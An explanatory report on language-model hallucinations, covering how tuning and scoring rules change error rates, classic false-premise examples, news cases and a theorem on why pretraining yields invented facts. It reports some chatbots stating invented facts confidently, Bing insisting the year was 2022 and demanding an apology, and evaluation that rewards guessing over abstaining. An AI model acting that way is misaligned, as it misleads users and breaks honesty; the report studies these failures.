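# False dates, records and names from language models, and how tuning changes their rate

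## What base models and tuning are, and how false answers are counted

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The models answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce wrong birthdays, made-up match results and record-holders who never existed, all of which read just like correct answers. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations.

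Developers build a chat assistant in two phases. The first, pretraining, uses only text prediction and produces a base model. All later training is called tuning, and it turns the base model into something that answers questions and follows instructions. Both phases affect how often the assistant states something false. Tuning might remove a base model's made-up answers, replace them with "I don't know", or add new ones, and researchers need to choose what they count with some care to tell these outcomes apart.

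### How a model writes a date

One of the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test is the exact date on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the reference answer as October 23, 2018. About a third of the test's answers are dates.

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "*Cry Pretty* went Gold on". It has no table in which to look the date up. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes the loop: the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), one token goes onto the end of the text, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole date is the product of the steps, where the bar means "given":

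P(October 23, 2018) = P(October) × P(23 | October) × P(2018 | October 23)

As an invented example, suppose the training text left the model with a strong link between the album and the autumn of 2018, but not with any particular date. The model might give "October" a probability of 30%, then "23" 10%, then "2018" 90%. Multiplied together, these give the correct date a probability of 2.7%. Most of the remaining 97.3% is spread over other, equally well-formed dates in the same few months. Sampling picks at random in proportion to these probabilities, so it would produce a wrong date about 97 times in 100.

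Developers can adjust the sampling. A low "temperature" makes the program pick the most likely tokens more often, and at the lowest setting it always picks the most likely one. If that produces a day in September, the model writes that day every time, whether or not it is correct.

The 2.7% may still be an accurate probability. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A calibrated model can therefore keep writing false dates. The reader sees only the date the model drew, not its probability.

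Wei and colleagues measured the calibration of models from 2024 in two ways. They asked each model for its best answer and a percentage for its confidence, and the models consistently overstated their confidence. They also asked the same question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the measure of confidence. By that measure, OpenAI's o1-preview was roughly calibrated. A model's repeated answers can therefore help indicate how uncertain it is, even when the confidence it reports is too high.

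### From base model to assistant

During pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and encyclopedia articles. At each position it predicts the next token, and the training program compares that prediction with the actual next token and slightly changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to make the actual token more probable. The result is a program that continues documents and treats a question as the start of one. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that GPT-3 was trained to predict Internet text, not to do what a user wants. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, which is a reasonable guess at what would come next on a page containing such a request.

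A base model can still answer questions if the prompt makes an answer the natural continuation, for instance by starting with a few questions and their answers. Its score then depends partly on how well the prompt is written. This complicates any comparison with a tuned model, which doesn't need such a prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same prediction objective but trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early tuned version of GPT-3, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers. Barolo notes that modern systems often use millions, many of them synthetic. The model learns the form of an answer as well as its content. An example that answers a question with an exact date makes exact dates more likely after similar questions, and an example that answers "I don't know" makes abstention more likely.

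Preference tuning trains a language model using comparisons between responses. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rank several responses to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the standard recipe when ChatGPT was released used about 10,000 examples for the supervised stage and about 100,000 prompts each for the reward model and the final training. DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods favour responses that raters like, and raters will mark down a false date if they check it but may well prefer it to an honest "I don't know" if they don't.

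Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). The model generates many attempts at a problem, the program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. The method suits mathematics and code, but its effect on remembered facts is less obvious, because a check that awards 1 for a match and 0 for everything else scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong date.

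Current pipelines run these stages in sequence. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the pipeline for Olmo 3, an openly documented model family. One base model goes through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples and then branches into separate versions. The reasoning version gets DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The instruction-following version gets another supervised stage before those same two steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, covers each stage separately. Outsiders can use such documentation to examine which stage changed the false answers. This is seldom possible with a finished commercial product.

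OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its tuning procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and mostly "unlocks" abilities that the model already had. This suggests that tuning changes which answers a model gives more than it adds new facts. The estimate is old, though, and Lambert's book describes a trend towards more tuning, on more varied data.

### What counts as a hallucination

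OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This report uses the word in that sense, for statements presented as fact and mainly for wrong dates, results, records and names. An answer of "I don't know" is not a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four had done so in their own work.

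An invented fact differs from a popular misconception. If half the fan sites gave the same wrong date for *Cry Pretty*, a model that gave that date would be repeating an error from its training text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separate such consistent errors from arbitrary ones, where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. Repeating the question is a rough way to distinguish the two. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong, which looks like invention. This test can miss inventions, because a model gives the same invented answer every time if the randomness in sampling is set low enough.

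Contradicting a supplied text is a separate kind of error, which Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call intrinsic hallucination in *HalluLens*. The answer can be factually true. In their example, a document in the prompt says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where the Games were held according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is where they were actually held but not what the document says. Errors of this kind occur in summaries and translations and reveal little about how well a model recalls facts from its weights.

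Bang and colleagues would narrow the term "hallucination" further, to output that conflicts with the prompt or the training data. By that definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because few people can search a commercial model's training data. Most tests count every answer that doesn't match a reference, so their totals combine invented facts, errors learned from the training data and outdated facts. SimpleQA limits outdated answers by including only questions whose answers do not change and that could be answered by the end of 2023.

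A false statement is a lie only if the speaker has the truth available and intends the listener to believe something else. Farquhar and colleagues set aside cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward as a separate mechanism. A wrong date on its own is not evidence of lying. If the model gives the right date when the question is reworded, that is still not enough, because it shows only that the weights contained the date.

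"Hallucination" is the word most readers know, but critics object that it suggests a machine with perceptions. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) proposed "confabulation" instead, which in psychiatry means a false memory that fills a gap without any intention to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) also argues for the change, while conceding that both words are anthropomorphic and borrowed from psychiatry. Researchers now define "confabulation" in nearly opposite ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it for an answer that varies arbitrarily, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, while Kim and colleagues use it for an error that no rewording or change of sampling corrects. When the model sometimes gets a question right, Kim and colleagues call it a "semantic illusion" instead. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

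### Counting the wrong answers

SimpleQA sorts each reply into correct, incorrect or not attempted. Three rates follow from that sorting:

- Accuracy is correct answers as a share of all questions.
- The error rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions.
- The conditional error rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

Some leaderboards publish the conditional rate as a "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does this, and includes partly correct answers in the denominator along with wrong answers and abstentions.

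An invented example shows how the rates move. A base model and two differently tuned versions of it each face the same 100 questions.

| Model (invented) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Error rate | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40 | 58 | 2 | 40% | 58% | 97% |
| Tuned version A | 38 | 22 | 40 | 38% | 22% | 35% |
| Tuned version B | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 45% | 100% |

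The conditional rate is 58 out of 60 for the base model and 22 out of 62 for version A. Version A looks far better on both measures of error but slightly worse on accuracy, so a ranking by accuracy alone would put it below the base model.

Whether tuning reduced hallucination in version B depends on which rate is used. The error rate fell from 58% to 45% because the model got more answers right, but the conditional rate rose to 100% because it stopped abstaining. The conditional rate is the share of failures that are false statements rather than abstentions, so a model that always answers scores 100% however much it knows, unless it gets everything right.

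Totals also don't show which answers changed. The simplest explanation for version A's totals is that 36 wrong answers and 2 right ones became abstentions, and that the model learned nothing. But tuning could also have produced the same totals by correcting ten old errors and spoiling twelve good answers. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish these cases, and many published results give only totals.

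Real figures can look much like version A's. Kalai and colleagues ran two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older, o4-mini, was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and gave no answer to the rest. When they told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. The weights were the same in both runs, so most of GPT-5-mini's lower error rate in the first run came from declining to answer more often.

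*KGHaluBench* (2026) uses a different denominator for one of its two hallucination rates, dividing by the number of answers excluding abstentions. Excluding abstentions can reverse a ranking. In the SimpleQA results from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was wrong on 19.6% of all questions and GPT-4o on 60.8%. But Haiku left three quarters of the questions unanswered, and it was wrong on 79% of those it attempted, compared with 62% for GPT-4o.

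Researchers also differ in how they classify replies. Wei and colleagues mark a reply as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, however much it hedges, whereas Kim and colleagues treat an explicitly unsure answer as expressed uncertainty. The original SimpleQA counts a vague reply that names no date as not attempted, but its Korean counterpart, *KoSimpleQA* (2025), counts it as wrong. *KoSimpleQA* also counts a reply as wrong if it says no record exists when one does.

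## The Channel crossed on foot, the bridge moved across Egypt, and other early examples

In June 2022 *The Economist* printed an essay by Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, arguing that the neural networks of the day were not conscious. His evidence included odd questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked OpenAI's GPT-3. It gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes, dated the Golden Gate Bridge's second trip across Egypt to October 2016, and said that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Sejnowski's lecture slides, *Brains and AI*, reproduce these exchanges along with Hofstadter's verdict that the answers were "not just clueless but cluelessly clueless". People still cite the questions, although Hofstadter later took a different view of such systems, as *Douglas Hofstadter changes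 his mind on deep learning and AI* reports from an interview.

Questions like these are called false-premise questions because they presuppose something that never happened. The *Cry Pretty* question has a correct date that a model might write, but no date is correct for the bridge, so the only good reply is an objection. GPT-3 instead repeated the words of the question and added a month and a year at the end, as an answer of that form requires. The question therefore mostly tests how likely a model is to object, and is a poor test of how many real dates it can recall.

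Sejnowski's slides also show GPT-3 answering the same two questions after a one-line prompt that introduced it as a highly intelligent question-answering bot. This time it gave the walking record as 10 hours and 33 minutes and said the bridge had crossed Egypt in 1978. This isn't a strict repetition, because the wording before the questions was different. Still, the record changed by exactly eight hours and the date of the bridge's crossing by 38 years. Neither change had anything to do with the Channel or the bridge, as one would expect of invented facts.

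### A walking record held by a swimmer

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bordoloi, a columnist for the Indian site Sify, asked it for the record for crossing the Channel "entirely on foot". The answer was Christof Wandratsch of Germany, who had supposedly crossed in 14 hours and 51 minutes on August 14, 2020.

Wandratsch is a real person, a German who once held the record for swimming the Channel. The Independent's *German sets record time for swim across the Channel* gives his time as seven hours and three minutes, 14 minutes faster than the previous record, set in 1994. Openwaterpedia's *English Channel* dates the swim to August 1, 2005, and lists three faster ones since, beginning with Petar Stoychev's in 2007. The current men's record in Guinness World Records' *Fastest crossing of the English Channel swimming (male)* is Andreas Waschburger's 6 hours, 45 minutes and 25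 seconds, from September 2023. ChatGPT's answer more than doubled Wandratsch's real time and dated the crossing 13 years after he lost the record.

The answer combines a correct name, nationality and stretch of water with a wrong activity, time and date. The model probably gave a swimmer's name because most text about Channel records is about swimmers, which makes such a name a likely continuation even when the question specifies walking. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation. The correct details make the error harder to catch, because someone who looks up the name will find a German with a real Channel record and may stop there.

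A reader's comment under Bordoloi's article quotes better replies, apparently from a later version of the chatbot. According to one, the Golden Gate Bridge has not moved since its completion in 1937. According to another, there is no recognised record for crossing the Channel on foot, and such a crossing is "technically impossible".

### People who have crossed on foot

That last reply goes too far, since several people have walked across the Channel in some sense of the word. Dover Museum's *Channel Crossing Biography* lists a first crossing in 1878 by an American named F. Fowler, on water-skis that were not towed by a boat. Time's *Sport* column describes a later pair, worn by an Austrian named Karl Naumestnik, as bamboo frames about eight feet long, each holding a rubber bladder, with hollow cones underneath to stop them from sliding backwards. Naumestnik walked from Cape Gris Nez to Dover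 in eight hours, while two other Austrians tried to follow and gave up.

A California lawyer, Dan Hodes, made a faster crossing in September 1987. Los Angeles Times' *Lawyer ‘Walks’ Across Channel* reports that he crossed in about six hours on 11-foot plastic floats, citing the Channel Swimming Association. A longer report in the Los Angeles Times (1987) traces water walking to European skiers who wanted to stay fit in the off-season.

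On August 4, 2015, Abdul Rahman Haroun, a Sudanese migrant, got past the security fences in France and walked nearly all of the 50 kilometres to England through the Channel Tunnel. DW's *Migrant who walked the Channel Tunnel, in court* (2015) reports that police caught him close to the British exit, and DW's *Sudanese migrant granted asylum in UK* reports that the walk took 12 hours. He later pleaded guilty to obstructing trains and received a nine-month sentence, according to The Independent's *Refugee Abdul Rahman Haroun given nine-month prison sentence*.

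Neither GPT-3's 18 hours and 33 minutes nor ChatGPT's answer matches any of these crossings. But the history makes the Channel question a poor test item. A well-informed reply would say there is no official record, and might mention Hodes or Haroun. A grader who accepts only "nonsense" would mark that reply wrong, a problem the bridge question doesn't have.

### Which model gave the answers

The dates make it unlikely that the Hofstadter and Bender answers came from a raw text predictor, though people often cite them as examples of one. On January 27, 2022, more than four months before the essay, OpenAI announced that its tuned InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, the service through which outsiders used GPT-3. In April, Mind Matters (2022) ran a test on OpenAI's "playground" web page with the default settings, where the model was text-davinci-002.

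According to a model index OpenAI published later, the company trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. The index classed the model as GPT-3.5. OpenAI had not used that name publicly before, so people still called the model GPT-3 in June 2022.

If Hofstadter and Bender used the default, their examples came from a tuned model. But they could have selected the older base model from a menu, and the name "GPT-3" alone doesn't show which one they used. The 2020 tests described below are much more likely to show base-model behaviour, because OpenAI did not put an InstructGPT model on the API until January 2021. ChatGPT had already gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF when it produced the Wandratsch answer.

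The examples are evidence that the model still gave dates for impossible events after early tuning. They can't show that tuning made the problem worse, because base GPT-3 had answered equally absurd questions two years earlier. They also don't show that tuning had no effect, and OpenAI reported that InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3.

### "Yo be real"

In 2020 Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 ordinary trivia questions, which it mostly got right, and then nonsense questions. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reprints some of the results. GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

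Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the prompt was the cause. Lacker had not indicated that the model could object, and the model was, in Cammarata's words, "not trying to be right" but predicting what the AI in the transcript would do. Cammarata added an introduction saying that the AI answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and then two examples of nonsense. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 now replied "yo be real".

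The playground could display the model's probabilities, which were 36% for "yo" as the reply's first token and 17.5% for "A". When forced to start with "A", the model answered that a quoit has two bonks. At temperature zero the reply always starts with "yo", but with ordinary sampling the same model and prompt would sometimes have produced an invented number.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* then describes a larger test at temperature zero, with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible and flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It flagged a question about how many kidneys a pencil has, but answered the same question about a cow. It also flagged a question about how many eyes a foot has, but answered two for a chicken and eight for a spider. The questions in each group have the same form, so the model must have used something it had learned about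 pencils and cows.

Other results suggest that GPT-3 relied on much cruder cues. It first flagged "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. Both examples in the prompt that began with "How" happened to be nonsense, and the error went away once the prompt included two sensible "How" questions. The hard-drive question is counted as a success in the 29 out of 36 because GPT-3 passed it with the revised prompt. In a further check, not included in that total, GPT-3 flagged six of eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" and "Where do people learn to play piano?"

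The model also had trouble telling nonsense questions from sensible ones whose answers can't be known. It replied "yo be real" to five of ten sensible but unknowable questions, such as who killed Jimmy Hoffa. It answered some of the others with made-up facts, such as that the New York Yankees will win the World Series in 2055.

#### Davis's test with three replies

After Hofstadter's essay appeared, rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, gave text-davinci-002 the "yo be real" instruction and found that the model separated the essay's questions from real ones. In a smaller version of the test in Sejnowski's slides, GPT-3, told to answer "Nonsense" to nonsense, rejected the Channel and bridge questions and correctly placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona. One sensible question and two absurd ones are far too few to show what the model was distinguishing.

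Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones, in which case it should also reject unusual questions that make sense. Davis also saw a flaw in the prompt, since in ordinary speech "yo be real" is a fair reply to a sensible question if nobody could be expected to know the answer. Davis's own prompt therefore allowed three replies, with one example of each: an answer if the model could give one, "I don't know" for a meaningful question it couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense.

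Davis reported all 25 questions put to GPT-3 with this prompt. The model gave a definite answer to seven, replied "I don't know" to 14 and "yo be real" to four. Three of those four were meaningful questions, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It was right to flag the fourth, which asked for the name of the Prophet Amos's pet lobster. But it answered "I don't know" when asked if Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*, or if anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

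Five of the seven definite answers were correct. One of the errors was a false date. GPT-3 correctly answered that Buffalo would see a solar eclipse on April 8, 2024, but also said it would see one on April 7. Davis concluded that the model sorted questions into the three groups better than chance but not reliably, and noted that the sample was very small.

Davis also ran some of the same questions with rictic's original prompt, which doesn't mention "I don't know", and GPT-3 gave wrong answers where it had abstained before. With the three-reply prompt, it had given definite wrong answers to 2 of 25 questions, or 8%. If all 14 abstentions had become wrong answers, the error rate would have been 64%. That figure is an extrapolation because Davis reran only a subset, but the error rate moved in the same direction as GPT-5-mini's did when its instructions encouraged guessing.

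#### Why announcing nonsense makes it easier to spot

There is a more general objection to the "yo be real" prompts. They warn the model that nonsense is coming, which makes the task much easier. Bayes' rule can give a rough idea of how much easier. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is the probability of seeing this wording if the question were nonsense, divided by the probability of seeing it if the question were sensible. Suppose a model "objects" only when the probability of nonsense reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.

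Absurd questions followed by serious answers are rare in ordinary text. If one question in 10,000 is nonsense, the starting odds that a given question is nonsense are 1 to 9,999. Raising those odds to 4 to 1 takes evidence of about 40,000 to 1 (4 × 9,999 = 39,996). If the prompt includes a warning that some questions will be nonsense, the starting probability might be one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, and the evidence only has to be 8 to 1 (4 × 2).

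Even a weak clue can raise the odds of nonsense eightfold. The words "bridge", "transported" and "Egypt" seldom occur in the same question, and that might be enough of a clue. Without the announcement, the same clue would raise the probability of nonsense from 0.01% to only about 0.08%, and the model would go on to write a date. The starting figures are guesses, and a language model need not carry out this calculation explicitly. But the argument explains how the same model can date the bridge's second journey in one setting and reject the question in another, with no change in what it has learned.

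Cammarata and rictic showed that the model's weights contained enough information to reject many absurd questions, so Hofstadter's claim that there are "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes" was stronger than the examples could support. But Hofstadter and Bender tested the model as most people use it. Few people warn a chatbot that their question may make no sense, often because they don't know it themselves. A developer can try to make the warning unnecessary by training the model on examples in which the assistant challenges a false premise. The prompt experiments can't show how well this works.

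### How one false answer invites another

A language model continues the text of the whole conversation. If that text already includes a straight answer to an absurd question, the most natural continuation after another absurd question is another straight answer. Hofstadter and Bender may have asked their questions in a single session. If so, the model's answer about the record for crossing the Channel on foot would have made it more likely to give a date for moving the bridge across Egypt.

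To illustrate the size of the effect using the same odds rule and invented numbers, suppose that a transcript is either playful or serious, and that the model starts out giving each a 50% chance. The AI gives a straight answer to 90% of absurd questions in playful transcripts and 30% in serious ones. At first, the chance of a straight answer is the average of the two, 60%. A straight answer is three times as likely in a playful transcript, so after one the odds are 3 to 1 that the transcript is playful, and the chance of another straight answer rises to 75%. After two, it is 84%. An early objection would shift the odds towards a serious transcript.

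The model generated those early answers partly by chance, so an unlucky first answer can affect the whole conversation. The larger 2020 test avoided this by deleting each question and answer before asking the next question. Published screenshots of long conversations usually show answers generated with the earlier exchanges still in place.

Sejnowski's "mirror hypothesis" is a broader version of this idea. It holds that nonsensical questions lead to nonsensical answers and sophisticated questions to sophisticated ones. This fits the Channel and bridge examples quite well, but it doesn't explain why chatbots also get sensible questions wrong, as they did in some of the best-known cases from 2023 and 2024.

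### False answers about real events

Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, with an advertisement that showed it answering a question about the James Webb Space Telescope for a nine-year-old. Its answer included the false claim that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had already photographed one in 2004 with the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope. Reuters reported the error on February 8, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

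In September 2022, NASA announced that astronomers had, for the first time, used the Webb telescope to take a direct image of a planet outside the solar system. This was a first only for Webb, but a small change of wording turns the announcement into Bard's false claim that Webb took the first such image ever. The error therefore looks more like a garbled source than a random guess.

The same month, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing replied that the film, which had come out in December 2022, was not out yet. It correctly gave the current date as February 12, 2023, but then told the user to wait about ten months for the release. When the user objected, Bing repeatedly answered that the year was 2022 and eventually demanded an apology. Much of the text written about the film before its release would have described it as forthcoming,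 which could explain the first mistake. The later ones look like the effect described above, since each reply that defended the wrong year became part of the prompt for the next. A few days later, Microsoft acknowledged that long sessions could confuse the system and limited conversations to five turns. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier errors from the prompt.

A year later, TechCrunch reported that Google's Gemini (the renamed Bard) and Microsoft's Copilot (the renamed Bing chatbot) were describing the result of Super Bowl LVIII before kickoff on February 11, 2024. Gemini's answer favoured the Kansas City Chiefs and included individual player statistics. Copilot's answer gave the San Francisco 49ers a 24–21 win and linked to web pages as support. The Chiefs won the real game 25–22 in overtime. Asking who won a game that hasn't started is also a false-premise question, but it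 is much less obvious than the bridge question because the teams and date were real and the web contained many predictions. The reporter found that ChatGPT tended not to make this mistake, even though Copilot ran on a similar OpenAI model. The software and instructions around a model can evidently matter as well as its training.

The last case concerns a birthday, the kind of fact Kalai and colleagues later used to explain hallucination. On April 29, 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT had repeatedly gotten wrong. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block certain information about the person from appearing, but could not correct the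 birth date or block it alone.

That reply makes sense, since a model has no table of birthdays that an engineer could edit. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI had made its Irish company responsible for European users. The Irish regulator received it in September 2024 and told TechCrunch in March 2025 that it was still handling the case.

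| Case | What the system answered | What was true | Tuned? | Searching the web? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, February 2023 | The Webb telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system | The Very Large Telescope did so in 2004 | Yes | Google said Bard drew on the web; unclear for this answer |
| Bing, February 2023 | The new *Avatar* film is not out yet, and the year is 2022 | The film came out in December 2022, and the year was 2023 | Yes | Yes |
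| Gemini, February 2024 | Super Bowl LVIII is over, with player statistics | The game had not started | Yes | Unclear |
| Copilot, February 2024 | The 49ers won 24–21 | The game had not started; the Chiefs later won 25–22 | Yes | Yes, with links |
| ChatGPT, complaint of April 2024 | A wrong birth date for a public figure | A different date | Yes | No sign of it |

All five systems were tuned, so the table has no base model for comparison. Search access did not prevent the errors in the Bing and Copilot cases, and it makes them harder to interpret, because a wrong answer could come from the model's weights, a misleading web page or a misreading of a good one. Only the birthday error looks like a simple failure to recall a fact from the weights.

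### Why anecdotes don't give rates

A chatbot that answers ten million factual questions a day and gets 1% wrong gives 100,000 false answers. If tuning halves the error rate, 50,000 remain, and one is enough for a news story. Embarrassing examples can therefore seem as common after a large improvement as before it. People also rarely post the questions that a chatbot got right, and Hofstadter and Bender chose their questions hoping to expose a weakness.

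Asking a language model a question once doesn't show how it usually answers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed. Two of the replies were yes, one was no, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" An article could have reported any one of these as GPT-3's answer. On March 18, 2022, the question got the same sensible "no" twice, which raised the suspicion that OpenAI was correcting bad answers by hand. But OpenAI had changed its default models at the end of January, so the later replies may have come from a different model. Two matching answers are also weak evidence of any change.

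Davis's test is better evidence because it includes every question asked with the final prompt, but there were only seven questions. Two of the seven answers were wrong, which is 29%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 71%. The interval also assumes that the questions are a random sample of some wider population, but Davis chose them to be unusual.

Famous examples also become less useful with age. The Channel and bridge questions now appear in articles, slides and forum posts, often with an explanation of why they make no sense. A newer model that rejects them may have learned to check premises, or it may have learned the right reply to these two from its training text. A similar new question about another bridge and country would help distinguish these explanations.

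## Why a base model invents a birthday

On May 11, 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI computer scientist and one of the researchers. They told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Two days earlier, they had asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation:

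| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning* | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | *Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning* | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games* | MIT | 2007 |
| The real dissertation | *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

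OpenAI published both examples in a preprint in September 2025. All of these systems were tuned, so the examples don't directly show what a base model does. But the preprint's theory is mainly about base models, and it explains why pretraining alone would produce false birthdays, which tuning then has to correct.

The first version of the theory, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), covered models that generate text without a prompt and never abstain. The second, in the 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in revised form in April 2026, added prompts and the option to answer "I don't know".

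Some models make no errors. A program that always answers "I don't know" never gives a false date, and neither does one that copies random sentences from an error-free training text. But both do poorly at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text the model hasn't seen. To allow for such models, the theorem relates a model's error rate to how closely it matches those probabilities.

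### From writing dates to recognising them

The proof starts with a task that is easier than writing. In this task, which Kalai and colleagues call "is it valid?", a classifier labels one statement at a time as valid or false. Half the test statements are valid, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary text. The other half are drawn with equal probability from all the plausible false statements.

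Any language model can serve as this classifier. It accepts a statement if the model generates it with probability greater than 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements, and rejects it otherwise.

The smallest case is one person with 365 possible birthdays, of which one is right and 364 are wrong. Suppose the model has never seen this birthday and gives every date the same probability, 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate is 50%. When the same model writes a date, it is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time, which is about twice its error rate in classifying.

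Theorem 1 shows that something similar holds for any language model, provided the training text contains no errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is 1/364 in the example. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the probability that the model generates a statement above the threshold and the probability that a statement from ordinary text is above it. In the example no date is above the threshold, so both probabilities and δ are zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 99.73%, which matches the actual rate to two decimal places.

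The proof has five steps:

1. Divide all statements into those above the threshold and those at or below it.
2. The classifier wrongly accepts every false statement above the threshold. Each one makes up 1/(2E) of the test, because E false statements share half of it equally. But the model writes each one with a probability of more than 1/E. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the classification errors.
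3. The classifier wrongly rejects every valid statement at or below the threshold. Let b be the share of ordinary text that these statements make up. They are b/2 of the test, and doubling that gives b.
4. The model generates statements at or below the threshold with a probability of at least b − δ. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of this, because there are V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, at least b − δ − V/E, consists of false statements.
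5. Adding the results of steps 2 and 4 gives the theorem.

Ordinary text is full of true statements that are individually very improbable, such as the birthdays of obscure people. A model that produces improbable statements as often as ordinary text does will hallucinate most of them, because far more improbable statements are false than true.

The proof applies whether or not a model writes one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala point out that any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next token, so the statistical problem is the same either way. People often blame hallucination on token-by-token writing, since a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" is committed to giving a date. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that writing in order may cause further errors in practice, because a real model has limited computation for each token.

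### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

The theorem guarantees little about a model with a large δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make δ small, because further training could easily improve the score of a model with a large δ.

Pretraining minimises a loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the training text. Suppose the model puts a total probability q on statements above the threshold, while these make up a share t of the text. Multiply the model's probability for each of them by a number s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss changes by

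ln(1 + (s − 1)q) − t ln s

At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this expression is q − t, and its size is δ. If q is 70% and t is 80%, the slope is negative, so the loss falls as s rises. The loss is lowest at about s = 1.7, where the model's total reaches 80%. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, no such improvement should remain, so δ should be close to zero.

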